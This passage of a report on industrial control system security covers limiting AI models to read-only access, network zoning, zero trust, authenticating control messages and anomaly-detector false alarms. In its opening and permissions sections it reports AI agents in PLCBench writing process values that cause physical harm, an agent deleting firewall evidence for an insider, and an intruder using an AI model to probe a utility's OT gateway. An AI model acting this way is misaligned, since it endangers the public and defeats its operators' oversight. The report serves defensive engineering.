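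A connection intended only for reading may also allow writing. *PLCBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could turn access to a PLC into physical harm, using real controller software attached to simulated plants. The agents read the controller in 142 runs. In 141 of those runs the controller also accepted a write command, and in 137 the agent changed a value relevant to the process. A model is therefore limited to reading only if something outside it blocks its write commands. Instructing the model not to send them gives no protection once an intruder has taken it over.

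The same experiments give a reason to protect the outgoing data. In matched tests, giving agents more detailed information about the process raised the share of relevant writes that led to physical harm from 44.2% to 64.0%. An intruder who can only read the waterworks' data cannot move a valve, but could pass the data to someone who has found another way in.

A utility that needs a model with write access can tightly restrict what it changes. The waterworks could let the model change only the minimum level and program the PLC to reject anything outside 2.6 to 3.4 metres. The intruder would then again be limited to removing about 20 minutes of reserve. But switching the setting back and forth every minute could still wear out the valve, so the PLC should also limit how often it accepts a change. *PLCBench* adds that harm can come from combinations of values, or from values close to a protection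 limit. It recommends that, where the consequences justify it, safety mechanisms should not depend on anything the same writable interface can change. Independent failsafes, covered in a later section, have to handle the cases that simple limits miss.

Another compromise lets the model prepare an action and leaves the last step to a person. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents an assistant for writing PLC programs, demonstrated on a small machine that sorts metal discs. At its lowest level of access, the assistant only gives advice. It displays code and checks that it compiles when the engineer asks, and installs it only after the engineer explicitly confirms. A person still approves the installation, but clicking "confirm" is much easier than reviewing a change, especially after the assistant has been right many times. The separate change process is still worth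 keeping for anything that could cause serious harm.

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. This advice does not rule out the restricted designs above, but the operator has to justify each extra permission.

### Zones and conduits

The standard method for planning such connections comes from IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control system security. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones, then define conduits, which are the controlled paths between zones. The network should block all traffic between zones that the plan does not connect with a conduit.

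The waterworks might put its PLCs, SCADA software and first historian in a control zone, with separate zones for any safety instrumented system, the DMZ, the AI system and the office. One conduit carries readings from the control zone to the DMZ through the diode. A second lets the model read the copy, and a third carries recommendations to a screen. No conduit runs from the AI zone to the control zone.

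Zones do not have to follow the Purdue levels. Two servers at the same level may belong in different zones if one receives weekly updates from a vendor and the other has not changed in ten years. An AI system should usually have its own zone for that reason. When a vendor updates the model, the new software goes to the AI zone and never enters the control network.

Engineers can divide a zone further, a practice called microsegmentation. NCSC gives the example of a sensor that may communicate only with its own controller. CISA's zero trust guide applies the idea to individual data points in a PLC, so one account could read the tank level but not change the pump speed. Many older PLCs cannot enforce such permissions, but some firewalls in front of them can inspect the traffic, allow read requests and block write commands.

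### Permissions and identities

CISA's zero trust guide, published on 29 April 2026 with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, assumes that an intruder is already inside the network. Zero trust means a system grants access only after checking who or what is asking and under what conditions, wherever the request comes from. The guide covers OT in general, and its main addition to the December guidance is practical detail about what to do after the outer boundary fails.

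For example, the guide tells operators to keep the office and plant account systems separate. If the waterworks follows this advice, an intruder who steals the model's office password cannot use it to log in to the SCADA system. The guide also calls for emergency accounts that staff can use when normal access controls interfere with safety, and for strict auditing of their use. It rejects wholesale use of office-style zero trust in OT as "neither reasonable nor feasible", since a control that delays an operator can cause harm.

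Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. It matters more for AI agents than for a model that only returns a number, because an agent can use any tool it has access to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes an agent that installs security patches and has permission to change files everywhere. An insider without administrator rights asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the evidence in them. This is called a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for them. At a waterworks, an agent that both answered staff questions and changed pump settings would be vulnerable to the same attack.

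The agencies therefore want agents to have narrow permissions that the system checks at every request instead of once at start-up. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That guidance concerns agents in office IT, so an agent with free access to a plant's controllers seems unlikely to satisfy it.

Each AI system also needs its own identity in the logs. CISA recommends an identity that investigators can distinguish from ordinary users and machines, along with records of the model's inputs and outputs. If the AI and the night shift share an account, nobody can tell which of them changed the tank level. Even with a separate identity, an intruder who steals the AI's credentials leaves entries that look like the AI's normal work. Short-lived credentials and a log store that the AI cannot alter make this harder.

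### Vendor contracts and testing

A list of components should cover the model as well as the software around it. CISA's minimum contents for such a list are the same for AI as for other software, and it refers operators to a G7 working group's discussion of extra entries for AI systems. According to the zero trust guide, vendors of older products rarely supply a list. Without one, the buyer can at least examine how the vendor handles reported vulnerabilities.

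The contract also has to cover hardware and connections. NCSC advises operators to identify every technology inside a product, because an undocumented device may create a connection missing from the plan. The unrecorded modems in the July attacks were an example. After attackers used default passwords in Poland, CISA advised operators to require suppliers and integrators to enforce password changes, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. For AI products, CISA suggests a data policy that states where plant data may go and whether the vendor may train models on it.

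The right to switch off an AI feature is of little use if the product stops working without it. The operator can test this before accepting the product by switching the feature off and running the equipment for a day.

CISA recommends that testing begin on separate equipment and become more realistic in stages. Early tests can use a rough simulation, and virtual controllers are enough when the physical effects do not matter. Later, in hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real PLC to a computer that simulates a water tank. The computer sends the PLC the electrical signal that a level sensor would produce, the PLC opens or closes its valve output, and the computer calculates the next water level. Because the tank is simulated, a bad decision by the model does not interrupt anyone's water supply.

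On such a rig, engineers can delay the model's output, disconnect the model, or make it send the worst values they can think of, and see whether the tank stays within its limits. These tests matter most for a writing model. The waterworks could instead run an advisory model for several months without acting on its advice, and compare its recommendations with what the operators did. The zero trust guide says that a separate test system may cost too much for some operators, who then have to rely partly on the vendor's account of its own tests.

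### Evidence that separation reduces harm

In the best-documented recent case of a missing barrier, attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 people. The attack, on 29 December 2025, involved conventional control systems, with no AI in the plant. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers reached the plant from a wind farm.

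Both sites used a private mobile network that belonged to the local electricity distributor, and a misconfiguration let any device on it contact any other. The attackers used this network to reach a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was connected to the plant's control network. They had also tried and failed to log in to the plant's main firewall, which this route bypassed.

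The wind farm had divided its network too, but its virtual networks depended on one central firewall, which the attackers controlled. They could not have reconfigured a diode in the same way. CERT Polska recommends blocking traffic between devices on private mobile networks and treating these networks as untrusted. At the heat plant, the separation had already failed, but operators quickly restored the controllers from backups, so no customer lost heat or electricity.

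On the same day, other attacks hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the farms lost communications but kept generating electricity. This supports designing local equipment to run without its outside links, as the PLC at the water tank does.

In January 2026 an intruder used commercial AI models to break into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Anthropic's Claude found a gateway to the OT systems, identified it as important without being told to look for it, and tried many passwords without success. Dragos, which sells OT security products, found no evidence that the intruder reached the OT network. But the gateway's login page was open to the office network, so the barrier that held was a password.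 Another intruder may guess the password or find a flaw in the login page, whereas a one-way connection would have left no login page to attack.

Statistics also support this, though weakly. In August 2025 Dragos published a study in which the insurance group Marsh McLennan analysed a decade of breach and claims data. "Defensible architecture", which includes segmentation, was associated with a reduction in risk of up to 17.09%, slightly less than the 18.5% for incident response planning. Companies that segment their networks well probably do other things well too, which may explain some of the reduction. Incidents also go underreported in some regions, according to Help Net Security's *Global OT cyber risk could top $329 billion, new report warns*.

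None of this evidence measures how often a one-way connection has contained a compromised AI model. The argument for using one depends partly on the diode physically carrying nothing back, which is a stronger basis than most security advice has. It also depends on people reliably questioning the model's advice, and that is a much weaker basis.

### Objections

Read-only AI is slower to take effect because a person has to act on its output. This hardly matters at the water tank, where an operator who takes ten minutes to act lets the level rise by 100 millimetres if it is rising by 10 millimetres a minute. A power grid may need corrections within seconds, and no person can approve those one at a time. However, protective relays and local controllers already make the fastest decisions, and AI may be too slow to make them. Control Design puts the delay from the translating software at 10 to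 100 milliseconds, while the control loop has to run in under 10 milliseconds. The loss of speed matters most for tasks that are too fast for a person and too complicated for a fixed rule. Blocking a spreading attack may be one such task, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still recommends human approval for high-impact actions by AI agents used in cyber defence.

Cloud models need an internet connection, but the plant's side of it can be one-way. The DMZ can forward readings to the cloud, and staff can read the results in the office. Encryption should protect the data in transit. If the link fails, the waterworks stops receiving recommendations but can still supply water. If security software inside the plant needs updates from a vendor's cloud, the zero trust guide suggests using a staging server in the DMZ to download them and pass them on. Equipment with built-in AI that only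 works with a live connection is harder to accommodate, and is usually best avoided for a vital process.

A more serious complaint is that many small utilities have nobody to maintain five zones and a diode. Andrew Ginter of Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways, writes in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* that the NCSC principles suit medium-sized to large sites. NCSC calls them goals rather than minimum requirements, and accepts that organisations with limited resources must prioritise. A town with one part-time technician could export readings once a week and run the model on an office computer with no connection to the plant. It could also forgo AI and spend the money on closing its exposed modems, which would have done far more good in July.

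Old equipment cannot support many of these controls. A twenty-year-old PLC may have no user accounts, no logs and no way to tell permitted commands from forbidden ones, and even a routine security scan can knock it offline. A one-way connection suits such equipment especially well because the diode sits outside the PLC and requires no change to it. But NCSC considers separating obsolete devices a temporary measure and wants operators to set a date for replacing them. Separation also has to allow for isolation in an emergency, when staff may have to run the plant by hand.

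## What does encryption protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A one-way link works for sending readings out of a plant, but commands must also get from the control room to a pump miles away, or from a protective relay to a breaker across the yard. Cryptography can protect those commands, though keeping them secret is the less important part of that protection.

### Secrecy and authenticity

Encryption provides confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read a message. Message authentication, a cryptographic check of a message's sender and content, provides integrity and authenticity. Integrity means that nobody has altered the message on the way, and authenticity means that it came from the claimed sender.

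An attacker who reads the command "open the inlet valve" learns that a tank is filling, but one who can send it can make the tank overflow, and encryption alone does not reliably prevent that. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted message. If a single bit distinguishes "open" from "close", an attacker can therefore reverse the command without being able to read it. Modern systems usually combine encryption with authentication for this reason, though a plant can also authenticate its messages without encrypting them.

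Engineers often have good reason to leave data unencrypted. Alshowkan, Evans and colleagues (2021) point out in *Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution* that grid measurements such as voltage and frequency have to be correct but need not be secret, and that readable data helps staff trace a fault. Secrecy still has some value, since the AI agents in the *PLCBench* experiments did more harm when they knew more about the process.

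CISA made a similar distinction in a February 2026 guide based on interviews with operators in five sectors, including water, energy and transport. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, the guide advises operators to sign OT messages broadly, for integrity and authentication, and to encrypt sensitive items such as passwords and key exchanges. Many of the operators had assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything.

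### One "open breaker" message

When a relay in a substation detects a short circuit, it can send a message telling a circuit breaker to open. Many modern substations follow the IEC 61850 standard and send such messages with a protocol called GOOSE, which delivers each one to many devices on the local network at once. GOOSE has no built-in authentication. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) explains that any device on the same network segment can therefore forge a message or resend an old one.

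A companion standard, IEC 62351, adds a message authentication code. The relay and the breaker's controller share a secret key, k. The relay uses a standard function to compute a short tag, t = MAC(k, m), from the key and the message, m, and sends m and t together. The controller computes MAC(k, m) from the message it received and acts only if the result equals t. An intruder without the key cannot compute the right tag, and a 128-bit tag has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to guess. If the intruder changes "close" to "open" in a genuine message, the tag no longer matches.

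The tag does not stop a replay, in which the intruder records a genuine message and sends it again later. The relay therefore numbers its messages. Say it sends "breaker 7: open, number 43" in the morning, and the intruder records it. Engineers repair the line, and the relay sends "breaker 7: close, number 44". In the afternoon the intruder sends the recording. Its tag is still correct, but the controller has already accepted number 44 and discards anything older. The intruder cannot get around this by changing 43 to 45, because the tag covers the number as well as the command and would no longer match.

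*Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried both checks on a substation testbed. Its rules tested the timing of messages and the two counters that GOOSE keeps, one for changes of state and one for repeats of the same state.

| Attack | Authentication code alone | Counter and timing rules alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying an old message | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
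| Forging a new message | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Flooding the network with 1,000 fake messages a second | Blocked | Succeeds: the rules lose count and reject genuine messages | Blocked |
| Dropping genuine messages | Succeeds unnoticed | Succeeds, but raises an alarm | Succeeds, but raises an alarm |

The last row shows a general limit of cryptography. An authentication tag cannot deliver a message that an attacker has dropped, so Herath and colleagues suggest a second network path.

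When devices share a key, any of them can impersonate the sender, as Tefek, Esiner and colleagues (2023) note in *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems*. A GOOSE message may go to hundreds of devices that all hold the same key, so an intruder who takes over one poorly protected device can forge trip commands that appear to come from the relay. A separate key for each pair of devices would prevent this, but the relay would then have to compute a separate authentication tag for every recipient during a short circuit.

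### Three milliseconds

Digital signatures avoid the problem of the shared key. The sender signs with a private key that no other device holds, and recipients check the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to sign. But signatures are slow, and IEC 61850 allows 3 milliseconds for a trip message to arrive. Other sources give the limit as 4 milliseconds, or 1 to 2 milliseconds including all processing.

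The 2007 edition of the relevant part of IEC 62351 recommended RSA signatures, an older public-key method. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying one took several milliseconds, so the 2020 edition switched to HMAC and GMAC, two symmetric codes, which means that both ends use the same key.

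In *RTS-ABAC*, Gstür, Keppler and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using four Raspberry Pi computers. Two acted as substation devices, and the other two sat in front of them to check permissions and authenticate the traffic. The researchers timed 5,000 round-trip messages for each method, against a limit of 6 milliseconds per round trip.

| Protection | Mean round trip | Within 6 ms |
|---|---|---|
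| None | 0.64 ms | 100% |
| Permission checks only | 2.20 ms | 99.90% |
| Permission checks and HMAC | 2.28 ms | 99.82% |
| Permission checks and Ed25519 signatures | 10.48 ms | 0% |
| Permission checks and RSA-2048 signatures | 12.22 ms | 0% |

The symmetric code added less than a tenth of a millisecond, and nearly all of the extra delay came from the permission checks. Gstür and colleagues also put their boxes in front of commercial relays from several manufacturers and simulated an overload, and the breakers opened as they should. An existing substation could therefore add authentication without replacing its relays, although each added box can fail or be overloaded by an attacker.

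The zeros in the signature results are less conclusive than they look. The test software ran in Java and Kotlin on cheap hardware, while *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) reports 0.022 milliseconds to sign and 0.070 milliseconds to verify with a common elliptic-curve method on a PC-class processor. A new relay with a fast chip could probably sign a trip message in time, but relays already in service may not be able to.

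Measurements are harder to protect than trip commands because there are far more of them. A substation sensor may send 4,000 messages a second, one every 0.25 milliseconds, and a relay may receive messages from several sensors. On a Raspberry Pi, Hussain and colleagues measured about 0.010 milliseconds per message for HMAC, 0.005 for GMAC and 0.0005 for a lightweight authentication code called Chaskey-12. Building and sending a message protected with Chaskey-12 took 0.072 milliseconds, which was fast enough for seven of the eight standard message formats but far too slow for the one that sends 96,000 messages a second.

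Tefek and colleagues avoid the shared key by preparing cryptographic proofs in advance. A trip message has very few possible contents. If three yes-or-no fields are unpredictable, there are only eight possible messages, so the relay can prepare a proof for each one before a fault occurs. When a fault does occur, the relay sends the right message with its prepared proof. The number of possible messages doubles with each extra yes-or-no field, so the method suits commands better than measurements.

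### Why so many plants go without

Modbus dates from 1979 and is still common in waterworks. A Modbus request contains the address of a device, an operation such as "read" or "write", and any values to write. It has no field for a tag or a sender's identity, so the PLC carries out requests from anyone who can reach it. This was reasonable when the only route to the PLC was a cable inside a locked building. Utilities later sent the same messages over radio, mobile networks and the internet. Alshowkan and colleagues list several other protocols with the same gap, including EtherCAT, Powerlink and the basic version of DNP3, which many North American utilities use.

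Some industrial protocols have secure versions. With DNP3 Secure Authentication, a device can refuse a critical command until the sender proves that it holds the key. IEC 62351 covers security for IEC 61850 and other power protocols. The Modbus Organization's *Modbus Security* (2018) announced a version of Modbus that wraps each message in TLS, the protocol that protects websites, and gives both ends a digital certificate to prove their identity. Modbus over serial cable is still unprotected, but a draft proposal, the IETF's *Security Protocol for Modbus Serial Link* (2026), is meant to secure it. MeriTalk quotes CISA as writing that secure versions of industrial protocols have been available "for over two decades". That overstates how long Modbus users have had one, though DNP3 users have had one for a long time.

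Operators gave CISA practical reasons for holding back on secure communication. Upgrading a component to support it can cost as much as the component did, sometimes with a licence fee on top. Someone also has to issue, renew and revoke certificates. That work tends not to belong clearly to either the operators who manage the field devices or the security staff who manage certificates, and most of those interviewed needed outside help with it. Operators also feared that added delay or a failed check would block a message the plant needed. They saw network segmentation and monitoring as more predictable ways to spend the same money.

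Segmenting the network before encrypting its traffic is a defensible choice for a utility that has done neither. A plant with no firewall in front of its PLCs should start with one. But segmentation does not stop an intruder who is already inside the segment, where every unauthenticated PLC accepts commands from any machine.

A cheaper compromise is to "wrap" the old protocol. A gateway at each end of a link adds and checks the tag, while the PLC keeps using plain Modbus. The connection between the gateway and the PLC stays exposed, so the gateway belongs in the same locked cabinet as the PLC.

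A secure protocol can also be badly configured. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) scanned the internet for systems using OPC UA, a newer industrial protocol with good security built in. Of the 1,114 it found, 92% had configuration faults, and 26% had communication security switched off. Operators who expose such systems to the internet are probably more careless than most, and the survey is six years old, so the figures may well overstate the problem in plants today. They still suggest that vendors should ship the security features switched on.

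### Two railways

On the night of 25 August 2023, someone broadcast Poland's "radio-stop" signal near Szczecin. Railway staff use this signal to prevent collisions by making nearby trains brake at once. At least 20 trains stopped, according to Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*. The article cites Wired's reporting that the radio system had neither encryption nor authentication.

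More false signals followed. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) counted nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed in at least four regions over the weekend, and Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reported another 25 stopped on the Tuesday. Police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* reported a Polish security official's allegation that the sabotage was in support of Russia, while Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cited a cybersecurity website's view that it was most likely a prank. Białystok and Szczecin are at opposite ends of the country, so the arrests do not show that one group was responsible for all the incidents.

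Encrypting the signal would have achieved little, because everyone knows what "stop" means and an attacker could have recorded and replayed the encrypted version. Authentication with a counter would have prevented the false stops, but a genuine warning would then fail if the sender's key were missing or out of date. A railway might reasonably accept some false stops to avoid that risk, because a standing train is usually safe, but this reasoning does not apply to commands that can make a train less safe.

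The American case is more worrying for that reason. Long freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes from the rear. On 10 July 2025 CISA disclosed that this radio link has only weak authentication. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) says an attacker could send brake commands that stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail. The devices check each message with a checksum, which catches errors from radio noise, but anyone can calculate a correct one because it uses no secret key.

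CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw, and an attacker cannot exploit it over the internet. The protocol is an industry standard that several manufacturers implement, so one company cannot fix it alone. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, said no software fix was planned. The Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols to replace the current devices.

### Links through someone else's network

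A railway or water utility rarely owns every cable and radio mast that carries its messages. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* guide on isolating vital systems, published in July 2026 with partner agencies, tells operators to treat every service from a telecoms carrier as "untrusted and potentially hostile". It also tells them to use a dedicated encryption device for these links and never to rely on the encryption built into operational technology (OT) devices.

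At the water tower, this would mean a small hardened router in the cabinet between the PLC and the mobile modem, and a matching one at the office. The routers encrypt and authenticate all traffic between them, and the one at the tower drops everything else, so no one else on the mobile network can query the PLC's status. Such a router would have blocked the attackers' route into the Polish heat plant in December 2025.

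The guide does not explain why it prefers a separate device, but several reasons are plausible. PLCs rarely get patches, and their processors have little spare capacity for cryptography. Staff can update or replace a router without touching the program that runs the pump. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the encryption reaches the router first and still has to attack the PLC.

Operators then have to defend the router itself. CISA's rail advisory warns that virtual private networks, the usual name for such encrypted tunnels, can have vulnerabilities and are only as secure as the devices they connect. *CI Fortify* therefore advises operators to disable unneeded services on the encryption device and to allow only trusted machines on the critical network to manage it. Carriers often use labels instead of encryption to keep customers' traffic separate, a technique called MPLS, but the guide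 says this gives no assurance of separation unless the traffic is also encrypted.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most of today's digital signatures and key exchanges rely on. Symmetric codes would remain secure with long enough keys, so the "open breaker" tag could stay as it is, but the relay and the controller would need a different way to first agree on their key.

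ML-KEM, a key-exchange method approved in 2024 by NIST, the US standards institute, resists known quantum attacks. Hussain and colleagues found that each of its three steps took between 0.04 and 0.12 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, depending on the security level. Devices exchange keys only occasionally, so this delay is negligible.

Signatures are harder, mainly because post-quantum signatures are large. An elliptic-curve signature typically takes 64 bytes. *Performance Analysis and Deployment Considerations of Post-Quantum Cryptography for Consumer Electronics* (2025) gives 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, one of the new standard methods, and about 655 for Falcon-512, an alternative. A standard Ethernet frame carries 1,500 bytes, so an ML-DSA-44 signature would not fit into one frame even without a message. Both methods are also slow on small chips. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on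 Ethereum* reports 23 to 72 milliseconds for an ML-DSA-44 signature on a common microcontroller and about 80 for Falcon-512. These delays are too long for trip messages on such hardware, but they would not matter for a software update.

The move to post-quantum cryptography matters most for software updates. An attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer, but can't use that computer to forge commands in the past. The danger for control systems is therefore to equipment that stays in use for a long time. A PLC installed in 2026 may still be in service in 2046, and if it accepts only RSA-signed updates, anyone who can forge an RSA signature by then can replace its software.

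Operators should therefore ask for equipment whose algorithms they can change, a property called crypto-agility. The new quantum-resistant methods may fail too. Researchers had proposed Rainbow, a quantum-resistant signature, for GOOSE messages before *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* described an attack on it.

### Training data, model files and encrypted computation

AI adds two things worth protecting, the training data and the trained model file. A January 2025 buying guide hosted by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recommends that operators choose products that protect operating data in storage and in transit to and from vendors. Keeping the model file secret is especially useful for an anomaly detector, since tests by Erba and colleagues suggest that a stolen file would help an attacker evade it.

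For training data, integrity matters more than secrecy. If an attacker edits stored records to poison a detector, signatures from the sensor would expose the change. Signing every reading is wasteful, particularly with large post-quantum signatures. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* describes a device that computes a short digital fingerprint of each reading, combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left, and signs only that one. Any later change to a reading changes the final fingerprint. In batches of 100, this cut the data sent from 2,536 bytes per reading to 140. But with one reading every ten minutes, a batch takes almost 17 hours to fill, so the method suits archives, not control loops.

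The engineer who approves a model can digitally sign its file, and the server can check the signature each time it loads the file. This detects tampering after approval, but not poisoning that happened earlier.

Ordinary encryption also doesn't protect data or models while they are in use, because software has to decrypt them first. An intruder who controls the server can then read both. Three techniques are designed to prevent this.

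Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. A waterworks could encrypt the levels of its tanks, 3.0 and 2.6 metres, and send them to a cloud service. The service adds the two encrypted numbers to get an encrypted 5.6, which only the waterworks can decrypt. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 how to do this for any calculation, but it is still far slower than ordinary computing, often by a factor of thousands. Small predictive models are practical when a delay is acceptable, but large language models mostly are not. The method also weakens protection against tampering. Anyone who can add encrypted numbers can add an encrypted metre to a tank's level, so the data still need authentication, and the waterworks still has to trust that the service ran the right calculation.

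Confidential computing is much faster. The processor decrypts data only inside a sealed area of memory that the server's operator cannot read. Cloud companies already sell it, including for the graphics chips that run large models. The buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to leak data from these sealed areas.

When several utilities train a shared detector, they can hide their individual updates with masks. If one plant's update is 7 and another's is 5, they agree on a secret random number, say 20. The first plant adds it and sends 27, and the second subtracts it and sends −15. The coordinator adds the two and gets 12, the correct total, without learning either update. But the coordinator also cannot inspect individual plants' updates for signs of poisoning, which makes one of the earlier defences harder to use.

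For most waterworks, it is simpler to run the model on a server they own. A model that predicts pump failures is small enough for this, and no outside company then needs to see the readings.

### False readings, hidden traffic and expired certificates

Cryptography protects a message only while it travels between two points. If an intruder takes over a PLC, as in the July attacks, the PLC still holds its key. It will put a correct tag on a false water level, and the control room will accept the reading as genuine. The same applies to a hijacked AI system with permission to send commands. A valid tag identifies the sender of a command, but the command may still be dangerous, so even a network with perfect cryptography needs the limits and physical checks described earlier.

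Encryption can also interfere with other defences. A monitoring system that reads Modbus traffic can detect a command to stop a pump at an odd hour, and a firewall that filters out write commands has to read them too. Once the traffic is encrypted, both can read only its size, timing and destination. The operators CISA interviewed raised this concern, which is a strong argument for authenticating messages inside the plant without encrypting them. On outside links, where secrecy matters more, the utility can decrypt traffic at the plant's edge and inspect it there.

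The most ordinary risk is that the cryptography stops the plant while working as designed. A device that strictly checks certificate expiry dates will reject a genuine message from a sender whose certificate has expired. Operators told CISA they worried about losing critical safety messages this way. Some considered not enforcing expiry dates at first and tightening the rules as they gained confidence. A utility could do the same with tags by logging failed checks for a few months before it starts to reject messages. Attackers can exploit this leniency while it lasts, so it needs an end date.

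The buying guide on IC3's site asks that expiring certificates "fail loudly" while critical processes keep running. An alarm a month before expiry is better still. A device whose clock is wrong may also treat a valid certificate as expired. Many plants get both their certificates and their time from servers in the office or on the internet, which they can't reach once staff disconnect the plant in an emergency. *CI Fortify* therefore tells operators to remove such dependencies beforehand, which in practice means running a certificate service and a clock inside the plant.

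## How many of the AI's alarms will be false?

A hijacked PLC can put a valid authentication tag on a false reading, so a utility still needs an anomaly detector to identify the intrusion. Even if the detector is very accurate, most of its alarms will probably be false, because attacks on any one plant are rare.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a detector checks a plant once a minute. Its true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attack minutes it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal minutes it flags. Staff who have to respond care more about precision, the share of flagged minutes that are attack minutes.

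Precision depends on the base rate, b, which is the share of all minutes in which an attack is under way. Out of N minutes, N·b are attack minutes, and the detector flags TPR·N·b of them. The other N·(1 − b) minutes are normal, and it flags FPR·N·(1 − b) of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels N and gives Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = TPR·b / (TPR·b + FPR·(1 − b))

Zhou and colleagues report that SRLR, the method that recovers a PLC's control formula from its inputs and outputs, had a false positive rate of 0.0068 and a precision above 90% on recordings from the SWaT testbed. Suppose a waterworks is under attack for 60 minutes in a year, and its detector has the same false positive rate and catches 90% of attack minutes. The detector would flag 54 attack minutes. It would also flag 0.68% of the other 525,540 minutes, or about 3,574, so only about 1.5% of the minutes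 it flags would be real attacks.

The detector is as good as it was in the laboratory, but attacks are much rarer at the waterworks. About 12% of SWaT's test readings come from attacks, and at that base rate the formula gives a precision of 95%. Catching every attack minute at the waterworks would raise precision only from 1.5% to 1.7%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alarm minutes to be real.

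An alarm from this detector is still useful evidence because it raises the probability of an attack about 130-fold, from 1 in 8,760 to 1 in 67. That probability is high enough to justify checking a gauge, but it is a weak reason to shut down a pump.

The example illustrates base rates and is not a forecast of SRLR's performance in a real plant. The precision and recall that Zhou and colleagues report under their stricter scoring imply a false positive rate closer to 0.002. At that rate, about 5% of the alarm minutes would be real. False alarms also cluster. Some of SRLR's came just after an attack, while the water level was returning to normal, and a plant with few attacks would have few of these. If each false alarm lasted ten minutes, 3,574 minutes would be about one interruption a day. But the 54 true minutes might also be a single interruption, so clustering reduces the workload without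 necessarily improving precision.

Counting faults lowers the share of false alarms somewhat, since an alarm about a failing pump is not false. If the waterworks also had 20 hours of faults a year and the detector caught 90% of them, about 24% of its alarm minutes would be real. It would be a reasonable maintenance tool, though attacks would cause only about 1% of its alarm minutes.

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

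### Test data crowded with attacks

Researchers need many attacks in their test data to measure detection. The table applies the waterworks detector's 90% detection rate and 0.68% false positive rate to the attack shares of four common datasets. The shares for SWaT, WADI and HAI come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), and the share for the gas pipeline comes from *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024).

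| Data | Share under attack | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|---|
| Miniature gas pipeline | 22% | 97% |
| SWaT, water treatment | 12.1% | 95% |
| WADI, water distribution | 5.8% | 89% |
| HAI, boiler, turbine and water treatment | 4.0% | 85% |
| A waterworks with one attack hour a year | 0.011% | 1.5% |

A real plant with SWaT's mix of normal and attack data would spend 44 days a year under attack, yet *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes that mix as "a realistically imbalanced ICS operating regime".

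BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated water network, spreads 14 attacks over a year of readings. That rate is closer to reality, though still more than one attack a month. Its hourly readings are too infrequent to test fast detection, and *DKD-KAN* (2026) rejects the dataset partly because some of its labels are wrong. Most evaluations still rely on a few public datasets, according to *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026), so a weakness in one affects much of the literature.

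### Generous scoring

Some published scores count a whole attack as detected if the detector raises a single alarm during it, so a detector that flags one minute of a 100-minute attack gets credit for all 100. Zhou and colleagues report that on SWaT, a neural detector called DAGMM has an F1 score of 0.22 without this rule and 0.85 with it. Without the rule, its precision is 12%, which matches the share of attack readings in the data because the detector flags almost everything.

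Even without the rule, scores that count individual readings give long attacks too much weight. One attack on SWaT lasted ten hours, as Nijsse and colleagues note, and makes up about two thirds of the attack time. A detector that caught only this attack would still have a recall of about 0.66.

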